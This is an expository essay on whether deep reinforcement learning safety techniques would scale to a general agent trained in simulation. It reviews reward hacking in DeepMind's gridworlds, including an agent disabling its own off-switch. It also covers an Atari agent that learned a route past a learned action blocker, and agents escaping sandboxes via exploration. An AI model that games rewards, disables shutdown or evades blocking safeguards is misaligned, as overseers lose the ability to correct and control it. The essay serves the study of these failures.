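# How far deep reinforcement learning safety techniques would scale to a general simulation-trained agent

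## The agent, the techniques and what scaling would require

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In deep RL, neural networks choose the actions or estimate their value. Deep RL produced the programs that beat the best human Go players, but also agents that earned reward in ways nobody had intended. Between about 2016 and 2022, safety researchers developed techniques to keep such agents from doing harm. Some restrict what an agent may try while it learns, and others block dangerous actions just before the agent takes them. Constrained RL limits how much unsafe behaviour an agent may show on average. Reward learning replaces a hand-written reward with one that a network infers from people's comparisons of short clips of the agent's behaviour. Side-effect penalties subtract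 reward when the agent changes things it didn't need to change.

Nearly all the evidence for these techniques comes from games, physics simulators and gridworlds (small environments divided into squares). This evidence does not settle whether the techniques would scale, that is, still work for a highly capable agent with a very wide range of tasks. For an agent that learns mainly in simulation, the question is also partly hypothetical, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, which learn first from human text. But at least one company has raised more than a billion dollars to build an agent that would learn without human text.

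### A household robot and its reward

Suppose a company wants a robot that clears the table and puts the plates away. Practising in real kitchens would be slow and would break a lot of crockery, so engineers write a simulated kitchen and let the robot's control program practise there, millions of times. The standard model of such a learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, define it by five parts:

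- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where one state fixes the position of the robot, every plate and everything else in the kitchen;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as commands to the motors;
- a transition function $T(s,a)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives a number for each state and action;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

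The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain whatever matters about the past. What the robot learns is a policy $\pi$, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward.

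Now let the reward be 1 for a plate in the cupboard and 0 for everything else. The direct route to the cupboard takes 20 steps and knocks over a vase, while a detour around the vase takes 23. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route is worth about 0.818 and the detour about 0.794. Since $R$ has no term for the vase, the optimal policy takes the direct route, which is worth 0.024 more. More training will only make the robot knock over the vase more reliably.

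### From XLand to Ineffable Intelligence

A simulation-trained general agent would be much more capable than this robot. It would be competent at a very wide range of tasks, with abilities that come mainly from RL in simulated worlds. DeepMind built two early and modest versions. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional game worlds and the rules of the games. XLand assembled goals from simple relations, such as holding one object or standing near another. The last generation of agents had trained on about 3.4 million different tasks and could make a fair attempt at games held out of training, including hide and seek.

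*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* followed in 2023 and introduced AdA (Adaptive Agent). Its memory carried information from one attempt to the next. Given an unfamiliar task in a larger version of XLand, AdA experimented and improved within a handful of attempts without any change to its network's weights, so a trained agent of this type keeps exploring during use. In both projects, the reward came from software that could read the state of the simulated world directly, and nobody had to work out how to reward care or good judgement.

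Later agents for simulated worlds have relied more on human data. SIMA 2 (DeepMind, November 2025) is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and follows instructions in commercial video games. It learned first from recordings of human play, then practised on tasks that Gemini set and scored. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) contains no language model. It learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft by RL inside a network that predicts how the game will unfold, but that network had learned from recordings of people playing. XLand and AdA are therefore closer in method to the hypothetical agent, though their abilities were limited to moving about and handling objects.

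Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, wants to take the purer recipe much further. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. The company raised $1.1 billion in seed funding in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. The British Business Bank, which contributed $20 million, calls this the largest seed round in European history. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

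Accounts of the design differ a little. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, investors at Sequoia Capital, describes an agent with no pre-training and no human data, which learns only from the consequences of its actions in a world built to teach it. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* uses weaker wording, contrasting the systems with ones that learn *only* from existing data. Huang and Lin support the approach with the example of AlphaGo Zero, whose rating rose from about 3,700 to above 5,000 once DeepMind removed human games from its training. That is strong evidence about Go, where the rules supply an exact reward and losing a game does no harm, but much weaker evidence about tasks in a kitchen.

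Silver's plans also blur the line between training and use, which most safety techniques take for granted. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, another leading RL researcher, published a paper arguing for agents that keep adapting over months or years, whereas current practice is to train a system once. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes continuous learning as a key part of their vision. Such an agent has no separate training period after which its risky experiments are over.

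The funding announcements from Index Ventures, Huang and Lin, and the UK government describe no technical method for keeping the agent safe. In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures says it pressed Silver hard on governance and culture and was satisfied, and it quotes his wish for a company "representing the best of humanity, for humanity".

### The five problems of 2016

Much of the research agenda goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They set aside superintelligence scenarios and asked how an ordinary learning system might cause an accident, meaning harm its designer did not intend. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which the kitchen robot can replace here. They listed five problems and sorted them by where the design had gone wrong.

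Two problems arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. One is negative side effects, as with the vase, where the objective covers the plates but nothing else in the room. The other is reward hacking. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no dirty plates, it can switch off its camera or push the plates behind the fridge.

Sometimes the designer can recognise the right behaviour, but judging it takes a lot of time or effort. The robot could ask its owner whether each scrap of paper on the table is rubbish, but no owner will answer two hundred such questions an evening. Amodei and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for the task of getting good behaviour from only a few such judgements.

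Other problems arise when the objective is fine but the agent has learned too little. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without disastrous experiments, such as pushing a wet cloth into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift is the problem of behaving sensibly when the surroundings differ from those in training, as when an agent trained in an empty simulated kitchen has to work in a real one with a toddler in it.

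Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to get worse with progress. A more complex environment contains more things an agent could damage, and an agent may need some sophistication before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. They suggested that this might explain why earlier researchers had paid the problems so little attention. They also doubted that anyone could list and penalise every possible "vase", so they looked for general remedies.

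### The gridworld experiments

A year later, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned several of these problems into experiments that anyone could run. Their suite covers eight problems in nine gridworld environments, each at most ten cells by ten. The agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps. In several environments, it gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step. The suite omits scalable oversight because the team found it too hard to express as a gridworld.

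Each environment has two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward $R$, while a performance function $R^*$, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want, including safety. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of robustness if the two functions are identical, since the agent then has the right goal and the difficulty is in reaching it. If the functions differ, they call it a specification problem. In their boat race, for example, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while $R^*$ counts progress round the track. The agent can earn as much reward by stepping back and forth over a single tile as by sailing laps, even though it makes no progress.

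The team trained two deep RL agents that were well regarded at the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is on-policy, which means it learns from the actions its current policy takes. Rainbow is off-policy. It estimates the value of each action and can learn from stored experience from older policies. Each agent trained for a million steps in each environment, over 20 random seeds. Because A2C was unstable, the team dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the published scores somewhat overstate how well the agents performed.

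In four of the five specification environments, both agents earned high reward but did badly on the hidden measure. In the boat race, they moved back and forth instead of completing laps. When they were supposed to water tomatoes, they stood under a bucket that made every plant look watered. They also pushed a box where nobody could retrieve it, and took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

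A2C and Rainbow behaved differently in the remaining specification environment. In it, a cell on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this off-switch by taking a slightly longer route to press a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, as theory had predicted for off-policy learners, although the team first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action it actually took during an interruption rather than the one it had proposed.

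But the same off-policy learning caused Rainbow to fail in one of the robustness environments. There, a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but then makes 90 per cent of its moves random, so it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the next state as though it could still walk straight to the gold. A version with an on-policy update rule learned to avoid the flask. Since off-policy learning improved safety in one environment and reduced it in another, neither result alone shows whether Rainbow is safe.

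The other robustness results were mixed. A2C did almost as well as possible in a guessing game against friendly and hostile opponents. Both agents learned to cross an island to a goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, ignoring a signal that gave its distance from the shore. Both also failed when the test moved a lake of lava by one cell.

DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* calls these failures unsurprising because neither agent had any mechanism for handling the problems tested. Leike and colleagues treat the suite as a minimal check. They argue that an algorithm that misbehaves in a tiny grid will probably also misbehave in a complicated world, but that passing the tests can't prove a problem is absent.

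For scaling, the split between robustness and specification problems matters more than the scores. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because doing so earns it more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. A more capable kitchen robot should drop fewer plates, but greater capability alone won't make it avoid a vase in its path. This argument seems right about specification but slightly too optimistic about robustness, because the incentive works through experience. An agent that learns about water by falling in can't use what it learns if the first fall destroys it.

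### Four conditions for scaling

Gridworlds are generous places to test a safety technique. The designers wrote the harm into $R^*$ themselves. Every episode starts afresh, so no damage lasts, and the performance function has access to every cell. Apart from the lava world, the agent also acts in the world where it practised. A general agent's designers would get none of this for free, and every technique from the period relies on some mixture of four conditions:

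1. The harm can be written down or recognised. A broken vase passes easily. It is much harder to say at what point a helpful robot has left its elderly owner unable to cook for herself, and the wider an agent's range of tasks, the more harms of this sort it can cause.

2. Mistakes can be undone or confined. Simulated plates cost nothing, and a simulated fire ends when the episode does. An agent that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator will make some of its mistakes in a real house.

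3. An overseer, meaning a person or a system standing in for one, can see and judge what matters. The owner can look in the cupboard and count the plates, but probably can't tell whether the robot has repaired the oven safely. Huang and Lin count it as a strength that agents without human data may develop non-human strategies for reasoning. For an overseer it is a difficulty.

4. Conditions of use resemble conditions of training. Engineers can vary the simulated kitchen in thousands of ways and still leave out the toddler. A general agent will also take on tasks that nobody had in mind when they built the simulator, and its own work will go on changing the surroundings in which it acts.

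## Exploring without causing irreversible harm

An agent that learns by trial and error discovers an action's value mainly by taking it. In DeepMind's island gridworld, stepping into the water only ended an episode, but a real kitchen robot that pushes a wet cloth into a socket may destroy itself on the first try.

### The assumption that every mistake is reversible

Every RL agent has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring what it doesn't. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) identifies two drawbacks of exploring: the agent gives up reward it could have had at once, and it may fall into a trap from which it can't recover. Most theory deals only with the first drawback because it assumes an ergodic environment, one in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel,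 2012) informally describes this as a world where any mistake can be forgiven eventually, and criticizes researchers for presenting the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

The assumption matters because of how exploration algorithms work. R-MAX, a classic one, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any move whose outcome the agent doesn't yet know well. The agent therefore heads for whatever is unfamiliar until it has tried it. In an ergodic world this is efficient, and there are theorems to prove it. Leike cites a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. After $t$ steps, leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

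$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the "diameter", the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to any other. Since $\sqrt{t}$ grows more slowly than $t$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But suppose that one state of the kitchen is a burnt-out robot. No number of steps leads back from it, so $d$ is infinite and the bound is empty.

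Averages are also misleading when ruin is permanent. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. Its direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. An agent that counted all the future deliveries it would lose would choose the safe route if it knew the risk. From its own experience alone, it could learn of this danger only by being destroyed, which would take about a hundred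 trips on average.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel propose letting the agent explore only where it can probably get back. They compare the agent to a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who at first flies it low enough that switching it off would land it safely.

In the formal version, the agent starts from a home state $s_0$ and explores with an outward policy $\pi_o$. At an unpredictable moment $T$ someone recalls it, and it must go home using a return policy $\pi_r$. The agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities $P$, so it holds a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the possibilities. The outward policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

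$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

Here $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's chance of getting home, averaged over everything it considers possible, must be at least $\delta$. The agent follows the most informative policy that meets this condition.

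The condition requires a single return policy that works across the possibilities, which is stricter than requiring that a way back exist. Suppose the robot goes down to a cellar with two exits, one leading back to the kitchen and the other to a dead end with no return. A way back certainly exists, but a robot that can't tell the exits apart has only an even chance of taking it. Safety is also a property of whole policies, so it can't be reduced to a list of forbidden states or actions. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action from the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

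Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. The algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average of the possible transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty wherever they differ, which gives a lower bound on the true chance of return. It first computes the best way home from every state, then the most informative outward policy that satisfies the bound. This makes the algorithm somewhat too cautious. In one small grid, it estimated the probability of failure at twice the real value.

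For the main test, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could get trapped in craters. They measured how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps. An ordinary explorer scored 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safe explorer scored 7,680 with $\delta = 0.98$ and 35,975 with $\delta = 0.70$. Requiring complete certainty ($\delta = 1$) made exploration impossible. Planning took about 6 seconds per step at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary explorer. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later algorithm that starts from a set of points known to be safe and extends it cautiously, with similar guarantees and less computation.

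The rover had two advantages that a general agent would often lack. It could measure slopes from a distance before driving onto them, and Moldovan and Abbeel call it critical for safety that an agent can learn about an action before taking it. The rover also only had to be able to bring itself back. A kitchen robot could break every plate and still return to its charging point. Requiring it to be able to restore the plates too would rule this out, but requiring the same for everything in the house would stop it from even cooking an egg. Somebody has to decide which irreversible changes matter. Greater capability doesn't help with that decision, though it should help with foresight, because a better model predicts more consequences in advance.

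### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if an agent is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment, then, under one assumption about the real environment, it is certain either to be destroyed or to lose any further opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The same is true of every other event the agent might cause. An agent therefore can't find its own balance between caution and curiosity and still be guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every such environment.

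To make this precise, let the agent choose an action at each step $t$ and receive an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ records everything so far. The environment's response may depend on the whole history, and the environment never restarts. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. For an environment $\nu$ in this set, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect after that history, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every $\nu \in \mathcal{M}$,

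$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This standard is undemanding in one way, because it compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*. An agent at the bottom of a crater counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. But the standard is still demanding because it must hold in every computable environment.

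An event $E$ is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable type of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for $k$ steps would make $E$ happen with probability greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise $E$ "becomes inaccessible". The theorem is that if the true environment satisfies the "No Heaven" assumption and the agent's policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach optimality only on average over time.

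The No Heaven assumption is that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't secure near-maximum reward more or less permanently. This seems like a mild assumption for a kitchen.

For the proof, suppose that the robot has pushed a wet cloth into the socket $n-1$ times and survived, and never does it again although it passes the socket every day. Now imagine a second kitchen that behaves exactly like the real one until the $n$th cloth goes in, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers even this absurd kitchen because it is computable. Since the robot's experience is the same in both kitchens, it leaves the socket alone in both. In the second kitchen, however, one more cloth would be worth 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the value of the robot's actual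 behavior below 1 by a fixed margin. The gap between $V^{*}$ and $V^{\pi}$ therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore try every computable behaviour infinitely often in every type of situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and the theorem follows quickly from it. If each attempt causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that $E$ has not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding $E$ over 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005 per cent chance over 10,000.

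Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as incapacitated if destruction has become "inaccessible" to it, even though that sounds like a good outcome. A capable agent in the real world has many ways to destroy itself, so one that has lost them all has probably lost many other abilities too.

The contradiction depends on the absurd kitchen, so an agent whose guarantee doesn't cover that kitchen can leave the socket alone. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability and maximises expected reward, isn't guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that this time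 will ever come at about 1 in 103. Another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent always chooses 0.5 from then on. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Because he never resolved the question, he didn't meet the standard of asymptotic optimality.

But how prudently such an agent acts depends on the beliefs it starts with. Leike shows that an unlucky choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

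Deep RL agents aren't guaranteed to be optimal in all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't imply that a successor to AdA will destroy itself. It also gives no timescale. Cohen and colleagues draw the broader lesson that safe exploration is a fundamental problem that won't go away as AI advances, unlike crashes of self-driving cars, which might fade with engineering progress. That seems right for an agent that starts out ignorant, because intelligence alone can't reveal a danger the agent has no information about. It is less clear for an agent that already knows a lot about what is dangerous, and the practical proposals differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

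### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. When there is something worth finding out, it hands the next action to a mentor, who might be a human. Its policy is a mixture,

$$\pi^{M}=\beta\,\pi^{h}+(1-\beta)\,\pi^{*},$$

where $\pi^{h}$ is the mentor's policy, $\pi^{*}$ is the policy with the highest expected reward according to Mentee's current beliefs, and $\beta$ (here a probability, not a belief) is the chance of deferring. The value of $\beta$ rises with the amount that Mentee expects to learn, about the environment and about the mentor's habits, from letting the mentor act for a while.

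Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ goes to zero. The mentor therefore has less and less to do. They also prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee may end up better than the mentor because it is free to exploit what it has learned.

They tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 gridworld. Some cells held dispensers that had a 75 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1. Others held traps, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

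Cohen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee can still cause a disaster while exploiting what it has learned, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The full agent also performs Bayesian reasoning over all computable environments, which no real computer can do. The mentor must be someone who reliably avoids the relevant disasters, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. This is a serious restriction for a simulation-trained general agent, since nobody can safely demonstrate non-human strategies in advance.

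A mentor who only blocks dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer that arrangement when the mentor can recognise the danger in time. They doubt that the mentor always can. A person may never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, but also fail to recognise it when an agent starts it.

### Avoiding what the model can't predict

An agent can also get its caution from its own ignorance. It learns a model of its environment, keeps track of where the model is unreliable, and treats unreliability as danger. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, combine this with curiosity. Their agent seeks out situations where the model is uncertain, because those teach it most, but only by means of policies that would be safe even if the model were wrong in the worst plausible way. In each round of exploration it solves

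$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n} J_n(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi,f')\le d ,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_n$ is the set of models compatible with the data so far, $J_n$ measures how much uncertainty the policy would encounter, $J_c$ is the expected total of a cost signal that counts unsafe events, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. The agent is optimistic in the first half of the formula and pessimistic in the second. As data accumulate, $\mathcal{Q}_n$ shrinks around the policies the agent has tried, the worst case looks less bad, and more policies become available.

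As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the cost limit in every episode, including while it is still learning. The theorem assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, that the truth lies within its stated error bars, and that a small change in behaviour can't have a sudden large effect on the environment. They say that ensuring safety without any prior knowledge is unrealistic, which fits Cohen and colleagues' result.

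On two small control problems, one of them swinging up a pendulum, ActSafe never violated the safety limit while learning. The same algorithm without the pessimism did violate it, but also reached a higher reward. The next experiments used simulated robots that navigate from camera images, with neural networks as the models. Because a network with random initial weights makes useless predictions, every method in the comparison first got 200,000 warm-up steps without any safety penalty. After that, ActSafe sometimes violated the limit, but much less than the other methods did. The proof doesn't cover this version, which estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction, and one would expect this especially when a danger is unlike anything in that data.

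The cost limit applies to a total, which may not show how bad the worst moments were. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths with similar total costs, one that stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and one that stays there for at most three. The paper also tests five standard algorithms for learning under a cost limit in a two-dimensional toy world, where the agent must get as close as possible to a point inside a forbidden circle. On the two hardest of the four levels, none of the algorithms safely settled in the best permitted region.

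### Whether a simulator removes the problem

Simulation is a good way to avoid these problems for dangers that engineers have put into the simulator. The agent can make destructive mistakes in simulated kitchens and enter a real one with knowledge it couldn't have gathered there safely. A simulator is also one of the sources As and colleagues suggest for the safe policies their agent has to start with.

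It is a weaker answer for an agent like AdA, whose exploration doesn't end with training. In the larger version of XLand, each task has rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent has to discover them by bringing objects together. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes attempts that last between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets. During training, AdA got up to six attempts at a task. Some tasks contain steps that the agent can't reverse, such as a wrong pairing that makes both objects disappear, but the next reset brings everything back.

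Under these conditions, an agent that blunders on its first attempt loses at most the reward from that attempt, and what it learns is useful in all the others. Training should therefore favour bold first attempts, which are the right strategy in XLand. But an agent with the same habit, faced with unfamiliar bottles under a real sink, might mix two of them to see what happens, and some combinations of cleaning products give off poisonous gas.

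Training-time safeguards no longer apply at this stage. ActSafe controls the choice of each new policy during learning, but AdA's weights no longer change, so ActSafe would have no new policy to choose. Any caution the agent shows in front of the cupboard must already be in its weights.

Researchers have begun to train it in. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, knew of no earlier work on the safety of agents that adapt in this way. Their method, SCARED, trains an agent on many tasks with both a reward and a cost, and asks for

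$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the total reward and total cost of the $k$th attempt at a new task, and $\delta$ is now a cost budget set by the user. Because the limit applies to every attempt separately, the agent can't treat the first one as disposable. The remaining budget is one of the network's inputs, and Moeini and colleagues report that the agent behaves more boldly with a large budget and more cautiously with a small one, including in tasks whose goals and obstacles lie outside the range it trained on. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up the same benchmark, with a shield that acts while the agent adapts.

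So training can make an agent explore carefully during use, at least in small environments. But SCARED needs somebody to supply a cost signal after each action, in the new task as well as in training. On its first attempt at a new task, the agent has no record of that task's costs, so it can rely only on what it learned in training about which things tend to be dangerous. If none of its training tasks involved chemicals, the budget won't keep it away from the bottles. The continually adapting agent that Silver and Sutton want would make many such first attempts, with no reset after any of them.

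The claim that simulated mistakes are harmless also depends on the simulator being sealed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that language-model agents in training and testing had reached real computer systems. An agent that can only walk around XLand and pick things up has no comparable way out, but a general agent that practises on real software might have one. An exploration bonus like the one in R-MAX would be as large for an unfamiliar network connection as for an unfamiliar room. Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment would eventually use any exit that stayed open.

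## Blocking dangerous actions before they happen

ActSafe and Mentee build caution into the agent. Engineers can instead leave the agent unchanged and put a separate component between its policy and the environment. The policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$, and the component either lets it through or replaces it with a safe action $a^*$. Even if a kitchen robot's policy repeatedly proposed pushing a wet cloth into a socket, the component would keep the command from reaching the motors. The hard part is getting the component to recognize which actions are dangerous.

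### Learning from a person's interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) relied on a person to identify dangerous actions. They wanted a deep RL agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, which they defined as any action the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training.

Their scheme begins with an untrained agent playing an Atari video game, slowed down so that a person can keep up. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watches every frame and blocks catastrophic actions. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action, and the software records every state, proposed action and verdict from the person. The team then pauses the game and trains an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict those verdicts. They set its threshold so that it should catch every catastrophic action, even if it also blocks some safe ones.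 The Blocker then replaces the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the team chose some outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent each of these catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

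Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from one death per 200 frames to one per 10,000, which is a large improvement but short of the team's goal of zero.

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving the penalty without blocking the action. In Pong the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile, but the agent never stopped causing them. They traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Attempts at catastrophic actions fell to zero only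 when the team froze the network's weights and made the agent always take its most probable action. The Blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent keeps learning, and the agent that Silver and Sutton want would never stop learning.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the agent can score more by letting the bird die, which the Blocker is supposed to prevent. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to score than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for much of training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This looked different from the deaths in the training data, and the Blocker did not stop it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with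 no oversight.

The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. Such a large improvement from so little work is encouraging, but the team only knew where to look for the mistakes because the agent had already died many times.

In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker stopped every agent the team tried, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. So an agent with a strong incentive to cause a catastrophe doesn't necessarily get past a learned blocker. The Blocker only had to recognise that a paddle was too low, which is hard to disguise.

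### The cost of the labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time $C$ that a person must spend as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times N_{\text{all}}=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label and $N_{\text{all}}$ the number of labels. The second form splits $N_{\text{all}}$ into the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, $N_{\text{cat}}$, and the number of observations the person must sit through for each one, $\rho$. In Pong a label took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. This gives $0.8\times166\times120\approx16{,}000$ seconds, or a little over four hours.

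The labelling took this little time because the agent was bad at avoiding the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that was already this careful, the labelling would have taken $0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6$ million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous work, or 333 eight-hour working days, even though the rule is simple enough to state in one sentence. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the danger is walking off ledges in many different rooms, an agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for a year or more. They conclude that their implementation wouldn't scale even to other Atari games.

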